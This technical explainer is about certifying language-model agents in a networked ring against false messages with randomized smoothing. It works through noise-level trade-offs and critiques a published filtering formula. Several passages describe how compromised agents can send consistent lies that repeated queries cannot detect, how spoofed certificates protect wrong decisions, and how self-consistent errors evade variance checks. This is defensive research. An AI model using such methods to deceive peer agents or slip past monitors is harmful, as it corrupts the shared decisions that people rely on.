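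The guarantee now holds only on average. At most 5% of future inputs will pass the test even though a perturbation has changed the decision. An attacker who alters only one message in twenty could in principle succeed every time without violating the guarantee. The example inputs must also resemble the later ones. In the ring, the agents' states move closer together each round, so a threshold set on first-round messages might not work for the tenth. I would therefore not use this test in place of a certificate for agents under deliberate attack, though it could help decide which messages to certify.

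Small numbers of queries are already common. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses 20 noisy copies to predict and 200 to certify. Under a simulated attack, its accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to the cautious bound that 200 queries give. That is probably part of the reason, but the attack was built against a different model and its size was measured differently from the radius, so the gap doesn't show how much the certified accuracy would rise with more queries.

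### When more noise shrinks the radius

Under the formula r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), doubling the noise doubles the radius only if p_A stays the same. Noisier copies usually lead to more varied answers, which lowers p_A.

Suppose agent 4 receives a single number and answers A if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and B otherwise. The true input is 0.50, the centre of this interval, so the answer stays A as long as the input changes by less than 0.1. The share of noisy copies inside the interval is p_A = 2Φ(0.1/σ) − 1. The table compares the exact radius with the radius certified with 100 queries at α = 0.001, assuming the number of votes for A is 100 × p_A rounded to the nearest whole number.

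| σ | p_A | Exact radius | Votes for A out of 100 | Radius from 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9999994 | 0.097 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 0.9991 | 0.094 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 0.04 | 0.988 | 0.090 | 99 | 0.054 |
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.085 | 95 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 0.683 | 0.048 | 68 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 0.495 | none | 50 | none |

The exact radius shrinks as σ increases. At σ = 0.15, fewer than half of the noisy copies stay inside the interval, so the majority vote is B and the smoothed agent gives the wrong answer for the input 0.50 even without an attacker. The same happens at any σ above about 0.148.

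If p_A were known exactly, the least noise would be best, but with 100 queries an intermediate level is better. At σ = 0.02 all the answers agree, but 100 queries can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ, which is 0.030. A larger σ raises this limit but eventually makes the answers disagree. The largest radius in the table is 0.054, at σ = 0.04, and σ = 0.05 is almost as good. At σ = 0.10 the vote is so close that CERTIFY would abstain more than a quarter of the time. Increasing the number of queries to 1,000 raises the radius at σ = 0.04 to about 0.077, which is more than any σ would typically give with 100 queries.

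### What the noise costs in accuracy

A larger σ also makes the smoothed decision wrong more often. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet in 2019. For each radius, they list the best noise level, the certified accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly with at least that certified radius), and the standard accuracy (the share classified correctly without any perturbation).

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy | Best σ |
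|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The third row can't be right as printed. With 100,000 queries and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.50 is 1.91, so no image could have received a radius of 2.0. The 19% probably belongs to σ = 1.00, where standard accuracy was 44%. If so, the larger radius came with a greater loss of standard accuracy than the table shows.

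These figures are now well out of date. The main advance was to remove the noise before classifying. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to do both jobs, which improved certified accuracy by a further 5.3% on average, and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reported another record after training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes.

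Smoothing also still outperforms methods that certify an image in a single run. In a comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the best single-run method reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14, while smoothing an older, smaller network with 2,000 queries reached 56.1%.

Denoising does not remove the trade-off. Hedayatnia and colleagues show that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, so the same relative error distorts the image more at higher noise levels. Consistent with this, *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that light noise followed by denoising left classification accuracy on unaltered images nearly unchanged (95.5%, against 94.9% without the defence), but heavy noise lowered it to 80.6%.

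Images also tolerate noise unusually well. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution image tolerates more noise than a small one because its content is spread over many pixels. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels, for example, reduces the noise to a quarter while preserving most of the picture. Agent 4's three numbers have no such redundancy. Whether the true value was 0.56 cannot be determined from a report of 0.66, so a denoiser would have little information with which to remove the noise.

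### Smoothing a team of moving agents

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the closest test of this drawback for agents. Four simulated robots had to reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid without colliding. Each saw only the five-by-five window around itself, encoded as 75 numbers, and a small neural network, not a language model, chose its next move. As in the ring, one agent's mistake could block its neighbours.

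Without any defence, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals when the observations were accurate, and 2.5% did under the worst of 21 kinds of interference. Ahmed then calculated certified radii with σ = 0.10, using 32 queries to pick the move and 500 to calculate the bound. Steering the robots with the smoothed decisions lowered success with accurate observations to about 65%, whichever version of the network he smoothed. He judged this impractical and let the robots act on the unsmoothed network, so the radii apply to a version of the team that he did not deploy.

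The versions with the largest radii were among the worst at the task. One of them had an average radius of 0.207, close to the ceiling of 0.221 for 500 queries at this noise level, so nearly all of its noisy copies must have led to the same move. A designer who tuned the system for the radius alone would have chosen this version, although only 57.5% of its robots reached their goals even without smoothing or interference.

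Training the network on manipulated observations, with a small extra reward for a larger radius, worked better. It kept the success rate at 95.0% with accurate observations and raised it to 77.5% under the worst interference. This protection is empirical, and the certificates could not have covered the strongest attacks anyway, because changing each of 75 numbers by 0.2 gives a perturbation of size 1.73, about twelve times the average radius of 0.141.

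In one study on a small grid, a third of the robots failed at a noise level that looks modest on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss in performance may differ in other settings, but this result is a good reason to measure it before relying on a certificate.

### A procedure for choosing

The order of the steps matters, because a σ chosen after looking at the certificates can invalidate them.

1. Fix the units. Smoothing adds the same σ to every number, so an error of 0.1 should matter about equally in each. If a message contains a position in metres and a battery level in per cent, rescale them first.
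2. State the largest perturbation the agent has to withstand, and the reason for believing that errors stay below it. If each neighbour's sensor is accurate to within 0.05, two neighbours can produce a perturbation of at most 0.071.
3. Choose α and the number of queries the budget allows. Dividing the target radius by the ceiling gives the smallest σ worth trying. For a target of 0.07, this is 0.047 with 100 queries and 0.028 with 1,000.
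4. Set aside a collection of typical inputs and try a range of noise levels on them. For each σ, record p_A, the radius that the planned number of queries would certify, and how often the smoothed decision is correct.
5. Fix the σ that reaches the target most often at an acceptable accuracy. If none does, pay for more queries, widen the decision regions or settle for a smaller radius. In the interval example, 100 queries usually fall short of 0.07 at every noise level, while 1,000 queries reach it at σ = 0.04.
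6. Certify new inputs with fresh queries, and leave σ alone. Trying five noise levels on the same message and reporting the largest radius can raise the failure probability to 5α. Nor may the agent pick a different σ for each message, because the theorem compares two clouds of equal width, and an altered message could lead the agent to choose another one.

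## How is smoothing applied to messages between language-model agents?

Hu and colleagues apply smoothing twice in every update, first to check what a neighbour reports and then to stabilise the receiver's own decision. The formula for the certified radius is the same as for image classifiers, but several of the conditions it depends on do not carry over. A designer has to restore them before the radius applies to the agent's actual output.

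### The network and its errors

The agents form a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows that show who can receive messages from whom. In the ring, arrows run both ways between neighbours. If x_i(t) is agent i's state in round t and f_i is its language model, each update is

x_i(t+1) = f_i(x_i(t), reports from the neighbours).

In each round, an affected agent k reports a false value with probability p_k(t) and its true state otherwise. The false value differs from the true state by at most δ_max.

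With probability p_h, the model hallucinates, meaning that its answer comes from some unintended function instead of f_i. An agent's own hallucinations are part of the random behaviour of f, so they lower p_A, and it does not matter how far off the answers are. The averaging agent from the earlier example had p_A = 0.958 and a radius of 0.173 at σ = 0.1. If it also invented a value above 0.6 in 5% of its calls, p_A would drop to about 0.91 and the radius to 0.134. A neighbour's hallucination reaches agent 4 as a perturbation, so the guarantee covers it only if it is small.

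### Two levels of smoothing

At the first level, agent 4 queries agent 3 several times instead of accepting a single report. Each time, agent 3's model works from a slightly different noisy copy of its input. Agent 4 treats the combined answer as agent 3's verified state. At the second level, agent 4 lists its own state and the verified reports, makes many noisy copies of the list, and runs its model on each.

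The formula for the first level is circular if taken literally, because agent 3's input includes agent 4's verified state, which in turn depends on agent 3's. The simplest fix is for agent 3 to recompute its current state from the inputs it had one round earlier.

Both levels combine the answers with a trimmed mean, the average that remains after removing the most extreme values. The number of queries depends on how much the first few answers differ. Each agent starts with m₁ queries and calculates the variance V of the answers, which is their average squared distance from their mean. It then makes

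m₂ = min(c × V/τ, m_max)

further queries, rounded to a whole number, where c and τ are constants and m_max is a ceiling. Hu and colleagues treat a high variance as a possible sign of manipulation or hallucination. Their implementation uses a simpler version with fixed variance thresholds.

The designer adds noise to numbers inside a text prompt. The noisy numbers may then be rounded or clipped to the range 0 to 1, as long as this is done the same way every time, because these steps count as part of f. The wording of the prompt is also part of f and can affect the results a lot. When Berdoz and colleagues told agents that attackers might be present, the larger of their two models reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning, although no attackers took part in either case. A p_A measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence for its value with another.

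Two levels also multiply the number of model calls. If every agent in the ring smooths its own update and separately verifies two neighbours, a round takes 30 smoothed answers, or 3,000 calls at 100 queries each. Hu and colleagues run the queries in parallel and argue that the delay is then close to that of a single call. It is more like that of four calls, because each level runs two batches in sequence and the second level has to wait for the first.

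### One update of agent 4

Hu and colleagues do not report their σ, c, τ or query counts, so the values in this example are invented: σ = 0.1, m₁ = 5, c = 10, τ = 0.002 and m_max = 100. Agents 3, 4 and 5 hold 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56. Their models average the numbers they receive, except when agent 3 hallucinates.

1. Agent 4 queries agent 3, whose previous input was (0.40, 0.42, 0.50). Five noisy copies lead to the answers 0.41, 0.47, 0.44, 0.39 and a hallucinated 0.90. The plain average is 0.52. Without the highest and lowest answers it is 0.44, which is correct. The 0.90 has also pushed the variance up to 0.036, so agent 4 makes the maximum of 100 further queries, and these confirm 0.44.
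2. Agent 5 answers 0.50, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.63. The trimmed mean is 0.56, and about ten further queries leave it there.
3. Agent 4 now has the list (0.50, 0.44, 0.56). Its first noisy copy is (0.52, 0.57, 0.65), for which its model answers 0.58. Four more copies lead to 0.44, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.50. The variance is 0.0024, so the rule adds 10 × 0.0024/0.002 = 12 queries.
4. Agent 4 removes the two highest and two lowest of its 17 answers and averages the other 13. The result, say 0.51, is its new state.

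The method works best in cases like the first step, where a single query could have returned the 0.90. Now suppose that agent 3's verified report had reached agent 4 as 0.74. With the same random draws, each of agent 4's answers would be 0.10 higher, but the variance would still be 0.0024 and the rule would still add 12 queries. The new state would be 0.61. The noise is centred on the number agent 4 received, so trimming has nothing unusual to remove. Hu and colleagues still expect smoothing to dilute false messages, by a share they derive from the ratio of r to σ. In their simulations, the defended agents did end much closer to the undisturbed result.

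### The theorem covers a vote, and the agent takes an average

The stability theorem of Hu and colleagues gives the same certified radius that Cohen and colleagues derived, with decision regions in place of image categories. The theorem holds for an agent that returns the region with the most votes.

The agents in this framework return a trimmed mean, which here is the average without the highest and lowest answers. Suppose agent 4's neighbours hold 0.1 and 0.9, and its model repeats one of these values instead of averaging them, as Chen and colleagues saw some agents do. The model answers 0.1 for six of ten noisy copies of the messages and 0.9 for the other four. If the range is split into three regions at 0.35 and 0.65, the low region wins the vote. The plain average is 0.42 and the trimmed mean is 0.40, both in the middle region, which the model never chose. That may be a good compromise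 for a group that only needs to agree on a number, but the middle is the worst choice for a drone that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

A perturbation well below the certified radius can also move the trimmed mean out of its region. Suppose 70% of the answers are 0.1 and 30% are 0.9. Removing a tenth of the answers at each end gives a trimmed mean of 0.30, in the low region. At σ = 0.1 the certified radius is 0.052. If f is the worst-case function from the proof, a perturbation of 0.027 lowers the share of 0.1 answers to 60%. The low region still wins the vote, as the theorem guarantees, but the trimmed mean rises to 0.40, in the middle region.

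The agent can easily fix this problem by first voting on the region and then averaging only the answers inside the winning region. If each region is an unbroken interval, the average of numbers inside it also lies inside it, so the theorem applies to the agent's output. However, the state can jump when two regions are nearly tied.

Another option is the median. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses it to give a guarantee for object detectors, which return the coordinates of boxes around objects in a picture. The median replaces the average there because a few extreme answers can distort an average, and because the median is an answer that the model can give. It has its own bounds on how far it can move, but the theorem about regions does not cover it, because the median can lie in the least popular region. This happens, for example, when 40% of the answers are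 low, 20% are in the middle and 40% are high.

Agents that choose from a fixed list of actions avoid the problem. In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) smoothed the policies of teams of two and four agents that had learned by trial and error. Each agent took the action it chose most often under noise. An agent could not abstain while its team was operating, so when no action led by a large enough margin, it still acted, but with a certified radius of zero.

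Mu and colleagues also point out that the failure probabilities of N agents can add up to Nα, and that dividing α by N corrects for this. With 30 smoothed answers per round and α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate could reach 3% in each round. Using α/30 for each answer limits that chance to 0.1%, but reduces the largest radius that 100 queries can certify from 1.50σ to 1.29σ.

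### Several shifted reports share one radius

The radius applies to the agent's whole input list. If k neighbours' reports are each off by d, the perturbation has size d√k, so the guarantee holds only while d is less than r/√k. With a radius of 0.15, the limit on d is 0.15 for one report, 0.106 for two and 0.05 for nine. Covering the threat model of Hu and colleagues therefore requires a radius larger than δ_max√k, where k is the largest number of neighbours that could send false values in the same round.

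Having more neighbours can also make an agent's decision steadier, which partly offsets the factor √k. Suppose an agent averages its inputs, gets 0.50 and has to decide whether the average exceeds 0.6. With two neighbours, its exact radius is 0.173, which allows both reports to be off by 0.122. With nine neighbours, the noise largely cancels out in the average and the exact radius grows to 0.316, which still allows each report to be off by 0.105. The factor √k reduces the allowed error much more when the number of queries limits the radius. At σ = 0.1, a hundred queries can certify a radius of at most 0.150 however many neighbours there are, which allows each of nine reports to be off by only 0.05.

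A designer can recover part of the loss by adding different amounts of noise to different inputs. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove that the guarantee survives if one divides each coordinate's change by that coordinate's own noise level before measuring the size. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the condition becomes

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + …) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

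Agent 4 can usually trust its own state more than its neighbours' reports. If it uses a noise level of 0.01 for its own state and 0.1 for the two reports, then for the same question about 0.6, p_A rises from 0.958 to 0.983. The guarantee then covers any change to the reports of size up to 0.212, compared with 0.173 under equal noise. The smallest change to the two reports that can overturn the decision is also 0.212, so the guarantee against false messages is almost as large as it can be. However, it covers an error of only 0.021 in the agent's own state. Hong and colleagues used neural networks to choose the noise levels for images, and report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. The choice is simpler for an agent, because the designer often knows which inputs an attacker can reach.

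### A compromised neighbour need not follow the protocol

The first level relies on agent 3 to run its model on noisy copies and return the outputs. An honest agent that sometimes hallucinates will do this. A compromised agent can skip the model and return 0.74 every time, with a little random scatter to look natural. Hu and colleagues note that a lie has to stay consistent over many queries to escape detection, but a program can easily do this by storing one number.

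Their threat model already includes this case, because the lie is drawn once per round and every query in that round returns the same false value. Repeated queries would help somewhat if the attacker decided separately for each query whether to lie. Suppose agent 3 adds 0.30 to its answer with probability 0.2. A single report is then off by 0.06 on average. Averaging five independent queries after removing the highest and lowest answers reduces the average error to 0.033, and the full 0.30 error remains less than 1% of the time.

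Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, distinguish faulty agents, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers, from adversarial agents, which do not follow it. The first level can catch only the errors of faulty agents. Lee and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for a similar weakness, because it gave more weight to agents that reported high confidence. They tested that defence with seven fully connected agents, one of which gave wrong answers and always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, the agents' accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% as they exchanged answers.

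Lee and colleagues propose a replacement in which each agent scores all the answers itself. It discards a fixed number of its neighbours' lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Accuracy stayed at 69.5%, though the test had only thirty questions. The gap was smaller on 100 mathematics problems (42.3% for the earlier defence, 54.1% for the new one), but moving the check from the sender to the receiver is still the right direction.

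The ring makes this harder, because agent 4 cannot tell from the number 0.74 whether agent 3 reported its true state. If the state is a position, agent 4 may be able to measure it with its own sensor. Otherwise it can ask agent 3 for the inputs behind the report, run its own model on them and compare the results. Digital signatures on the original messages would stop agent 3 from inventing those inputs and outsiders from rewriting reports in transit.

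Agent 4 can also compare senders with one another. The filter of Anand and Pappas trims extreme values across agents, whereas Hu and colleagues trim the repeated answers of one agent. An agent needs at least three values to remove one at each end and have one left. Agent 4 has three if it counts its own state, and trimming (0.50, 0.74, 0.56) leaves 0.56. This reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.06. However, where states rise steadily along the ring, each agent's own value is the middle one, so the filter can stop the group from converging.

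Larger groups can tolerate a filter set for more attackers than are present. With the filter set for six attackers, Anand and Pappas got full agreement in all ten trials for each number of real attackers (zero, two and four). A generous upper estimate of the number of attackers may therefore be enough, at least against attackers as crude as these.

### The most consistent agents get the fewest queries

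The variance rule suits estimating an average, whose error depends on the variance divided by the number of answers. An agent with more scattered answers therefore needs more of them. With c = 10 and τ = 0.002, the target is a typical error of about 0.014. Certifying a radius requires almost the opposite, because a large radius needs answers that are consistent, and enough of them.

The table applies the invented settings to three agents, with α = 0.001 and a decision region from 0.4 to 0.6 for the first two. The first five answers are assumed to give the true variance.

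| Agent's behaviour | Variance | Further queries | Radius if p_A and p_B were known | What the further queries certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0.50 | 0 | 0 | unlimited | nothing |
| Averages its three numbers | 0.0033 | 17 | 0.156 | at most 0.043 |
| Answers 0.1 (60%) or 0.9 (40%) | 0.154 | 100 | 0.025 | usually nothing |

The most stable agent gets no certificate because five answers are too few to certify any radius. The least stable agent gets the full 100 queries, but it needs 66 votes for a certificate and can expect about 60. In about 9% of cases, though, its first five answers are all the same, so it looks perfectly stable. The variance is then zero, and the agent makes no further queries.

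Much of the variance comes from the defender's own noise. For the averaging agent, doubling σ quadruples the variance and raises the number of further queries from 17 to 67, even without an attack or hallucination. A designer who uses the variance as a warning sign should compare it with the level that σ produces under normal conditions.

A designer can correct the allocation by basing the number of queries on the target radius. A radius of σ takes at least 40 queries, so even an agent that answers consistently should get that many. The designer can still use the variance rule to choose how many extra answers the reported number needs. Voráček's confidence sequences are another option, and they would also let an agent collect more answers when it falls just short of a certificate. With the variance rule and the standard bound, the agent should certify from the second batch alone, because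 the size of that batch is fixed before it begins.

More queries do not solve the problem of errors that repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked language models factual questions and drew 15 random answers to each, in addition to the model's single most likely answer. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers agreed in meaning and were wrong. Across nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. (These models date from 2024.)

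Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that, like the variance rule, measures how much repeated answers differ. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. They always asked exactly the same question, so noise in the input might make the answers vary for some repeated errors in the ring, but the variance cannot be relied on to reveal them.

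A second model from a different developer is a better check. A larger model from another family consistently repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made self-consistent errors. Agent 4 should therefore use a different language model from agent 3's when it recomputes agent 3's state from the original inputs.

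## Do the radius and the noise level decide whether a false message is filtered?

Hu and colleagues propose that they do. Their formula for the error that a smoothed agent passes on is

size of the outgoing perturbation ≈ |δ| × (1 − Φ(r/σ)).

The incoming perturbation δ is the error in the agent's input, and the outgoing perturbation is the resulting error in its new state. Hu and colleagues describe Φ(r/σ) as the probability that the agent recognises the perturbation and filters it out. If r equals σ, for example, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so 16% of the error should remain. A report that is off by 0.30 would then shift agent 4's state by about 0.05. (Hu and colleagues multiply the factors of successive agents to predict how an error fades along a chain.)

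They write the formula with an "approximately equal" sign and give no derivation. The formula doesn't follow from their stability theorem, because it compares r only with σ, while the theorem compares the size of the perturbation with r.

### The idea behind the formula

Trimming or averaging reduces the effect of an occasional invented answer, such as the 0.90 in the earlier example. Hu and colleagues extend this reasoning to false messages, which they regard as one more "noise sample" that departs from the truth. They appeal to the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent answers approaches a fixed value, and they take this value to be the answer the agent should have given.

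But the value depends on the input the agent received. When agent 3's report arrives as 0.74, more queries only bring agent 4 closer to 0.60, which is the wrong number. At σ = 0.1, the typical distance from 0.60 falls from about 0.014 with 17 answers to about 0.002 with 1,000. The argument works only for errors that differ from query to query, not for one that all the queries share.

### What r/σ measures

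Suppose the defender assigns all the probability outside the leading region to the runner-up, so that r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Dividing by σ leaves Φ⁻¹(p_A), and applying Φ turns this back into p_A. The noise level cancels, and the formula becomes

size of the outgoing perturbation ≈ |δ| × (1 − p_A).

An agent that makes the same decision on 90% of noisy copies would therefore remove 90% of any false message. (With a separate value for p_B the result is a little higher. For the averaging agent with a region from 0.4 to 0.6, p_A is 0.917 and Φ(r/σ) is 0.94.)

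However, p_A measures consistency, which is the chance that the agent's decision stays the same under the noise the defender adds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) interprets the probability in the radius formula this way in a different setting. There, the sign of a number called the advantage determines whether training encourages or discourages a language model's answer. The paper calculates how far the scoring network's parameters can move before the sign flips, and obtains the same distance from σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability that random noise leaves the sign unchanged.

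Suppose agent 4 averages its three numbers and decides whether the result exceeds 0.6. If the perturbation δ were a random draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed decision would change with probability exactly 1 − Φ(r/σ), which is 4.2% at σ = 0.1. Hu and colleagues' comparison of a false message to a noise sample fits this case, but 1 − Φ(r/σ) is then the probability that the decision changes, not the share of the error that remains.

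The random perturbations in this example have a typical size of 0.17, and about one in 24 changes the decision. But an attacker has no reason to choose δ at random, and one who can alter all three numbers can change the decision every time with a perturbation of size 0.18.

In practice the defender has only a lower bound on p_A, and Φ(r/σ) then equals this bound. The predicted filtering therefore depends on the number of queries. For an agent that always answers 0.50, and so passes on no error, the formula with α = 0.001 predicts that 29% of an error gets through after 20 queries, 6.7% after 100 and 0.7% after 1,000.

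### Checking the formula on simple agents

For some agents, the true outgoing error is easy to calculate. The table uses the exact p_A and assumes that each agent reports the plain average of many answers.

| Agent | σ | p_A | Incoming error | Outgoing error by the formula | True outgoing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages three numbers, border at 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.958 | 0.30 in one report | 0.013 | 0.10 |
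| The same agent | 0.2 | 0.807 | 0.30 in one report | 0.058 | 0.10 |
| The same agent, border at 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.30 in one report | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Answers 0.1 on one side of a flat border and 0.9 on the other | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.06, towards the border | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Ignores its input and answers 0.1 (60%) or 0.9 (40%) at random | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 in one report | 0.12 | 0 |

When one report is false, the averaging agent passes on a third of its error at any noise level, because averaging removes the added noise but only reduces the error. Doubling σ changes the formula's prediction more than fourfold, while the true error stays the same.

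The third row is more troubling. Moving the border from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the predicted error from 0.013 to 0.0001 without changing any of the agent's answers. It only changes which answers the designer counts as the same decision, so a designer could make the filtering look almost perfect just by drawing wider decision regions.

The fourth agent triples the error. If it returned the majority answer instead of the average, its state would jump from 0.1 to 0.9, and an incoming error of 0.06 would become an outgoing error of 0.80. The last agent ignores its messages, so it passes on no error, but the formula predicts 0.12 because the agent's answers are inconsistent. The formula can overestimate or underestimate the error, so it doesn't give an upper limit.

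The formula also filters false messages where the theorem guarantees no protection. When an agent is evenly split between two decisions, the certified radius r is zero, and any perturbation might change the outcome. But Φ(0) is 0.5, so the formula still removes half of every false message.

A certificate for decision regions gives a crude limit on the outgoing error. Suppose the agent votes on a region and then averages only the answers inside it. If |δ| is less than r, the new state stays in the same region as the correct one, so the two differ by at most the region's width. For the region from 0.4 to 0.6, the limit is 0.2, which may be more than the incoming error. If |δ| is r or more, the certificate gives no limit.

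### The size of the perturbation has to enter

The shifted-probability bound, which Hu and colleagues use in their own proof, shows how r, σ and |δ| work together. With r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), it says that after a perturbation each noisy query still leads to the original region with a probability of at least

Φ((r − |δ|)/σ).

Without a perturbation, the guaranteed probability equals p_A. It falls as |δ| grows and reaches one half when |δ| equals r. The table shows this probability at two noise levels, both with p_A = 0.9. Hu and colleagues' formula gives a filtering probability of 0.90 for every entry.

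| Size of perturbation | σ = 0.1 (r = 0.128) | σ = 0.2 (r = 0.256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.128 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

A perturbation of size 0.20 can overturn the vote at the lower noise level but not at the higher one, even though r/σ is 1.28 at both. These are worst-case probabilities, so an agent may do better.

In practice, more noise usually lowers p_A. The table holds p_A fixed, so its right-hand column shows the improvement from a higher noise level without this drawback.

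The averaging agent with its border at 0.6 has a radius of 0.173 at every noise level. When a perturbation points straight at the border, the majority changes at that distance, and σ determines how gradually the vote shifts around it. A perturbation of size 0.10 in that direction leaves the original decision with 93% of the vote at σ = 0.05, 77% at σ = 0.1 and 64% at σ = 0.2. At size 0.25, which is beyond the radius, the shares are 6%, 22% and 35%.

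This affects how many queries the agent needs. If the right decision has 93% of the vote, a hundred queries will almost always identify it, but if it has 64%, the procedure PREDICT will often get fewer than the 67 votes it needs. A high r/σ helps because it gives the right decision a large majority when the input is accurate. The majority that remains after an attack depends on (r − |δ|)/σ.

### A certificate can protect the wrong answer

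Agent 4 doesn't know |δ| and can calculate a radius only around the numbers it received. If the true input lies within that radius, the error doesn't change the decision. But the certificate doesn't remove a false number or show that it is false.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest input on which the decision might change. If the input is accurate, no attack within that distance can succeed. But if an attacker has already moved the input across a decision boundary, the certificate may be giving the distance back to the correct decision.

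In the ring, agent 4 should receive (0.50, 0.44, 0.56) and must decide whether the average exceeds 0.6. The table shows agent 4's exact radius when only agent 3's report changes.

| Agent 3's report | Average | Decision | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (true) | 0.50 | not above 0.6 | 0.173 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | above 0.6 | 0.035 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | above 0.6 | 0.092 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | above 0.6 | 0.150 |

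Once a false message has changed the decision, the certified radius grows as the message moves further from the truth. At 1.00, the wrong decision has almost as large a radius as the right one had. The certificate is still valid because it covers only inputs within 0.150, and the true input is 0.56 away.

Attackers can aim for this effect. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes large but hardly noticeable changes to a picture so that the classifier gives it a wrong label with a large certificate. The paper calls such certificates "spoofed" and notes that they do not invalidate the mathematics, because the changes are larger than the certified radius.

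Cullen and colleagues regard a small radius as a warning sign only by rule of thumb, without theoretical support. They allow that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because attackers often stop just past a border. In their view, the only reliable signal is a missing certificate, which means that the decision is unproven. An agent can then ask for more information before it acts.

Reliable detection is itself hard. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows how to turn a reliable detector into a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier paired with a detector labels the unaltered input correctly without an alarm, and for any perturbation up to size ε either gives the right label or raises an alarm. A new classifier could then resist perturbations up to ε/2 without any alarm. It would search within ε/2 of the received input for an input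 that the detector accepts, and return the original classifier's label for it. The search always succeeds because the unaltered input is within that distance. Any other accepted input it finds is within ε of the unaltered one, so its label is also correct.

The search may take far too long to run, hence the "nearly" in the paper's title. The paper uses the result mainly to test claims. One detector's reported performance would have implied a breakthrough in classification, where the best robust accuracy at the relevant perturbation size was only 30%. The paper considers the comparison less meaningful for certified defences, because a classifier with unlimited time might well earn better certificates than those in use.

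In the ring, agent 4 can sometimes use the previous round to recognise a false report. Suppose that in that round agent 3 truthfully reported 0.40 and agent 4 held 0.50. If agent 3 averages its own state with those of its two neighbours, its new state must lie between 0.30 and 0.63, whatever agent 2 held. A report of 0.74 must therefore be false, and agent 4 can reject it. This check depends on agent 3's update rule and uses neither r nor σ. It would reject some true reports if agent 3's language model did not average reliably.

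Lee and colleagues' message filter also works without r and σ, and its guarantee depends on how the agents are connected.

### Discarding noisy queries

A designer might take the word "filter" literally and have the agent discard noisy queries that look unreliable, such as those with impossible values or those its model answers with little confidence, and count votes only among the rest. This can make the agent look much more consistent than it is. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the share of surviving votes into the radius formula can produce a false certificate.

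Suppose an agent discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and 90% of the remaining copies lead to the same decision. The agent can't simply set p_A = 0.9, because the proof of the radius limits how fast a share of all the copies can change when the input moves. Here that share is 9%, the copies that were both kept and led to the decision. The 90% is this share divided by the share of copies kept, which also changes with the input.

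Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample with a confidence filter. An agent receives one number, in the ring's units, and decides between "low" and "high". It labels noisy copies of the number "low" if they are below 0.4 and "high" if they are above 0.6, and discards the rest. The input is 0.49 and σ is 0.1. About 18.4% of the copies are low and 13.6% are high, so "low" wins with 58% of the remaining votes. Substituting the vote shares into the formula gives a radius of 0.019, but the decision changes at 0.50, only 0.010 away.

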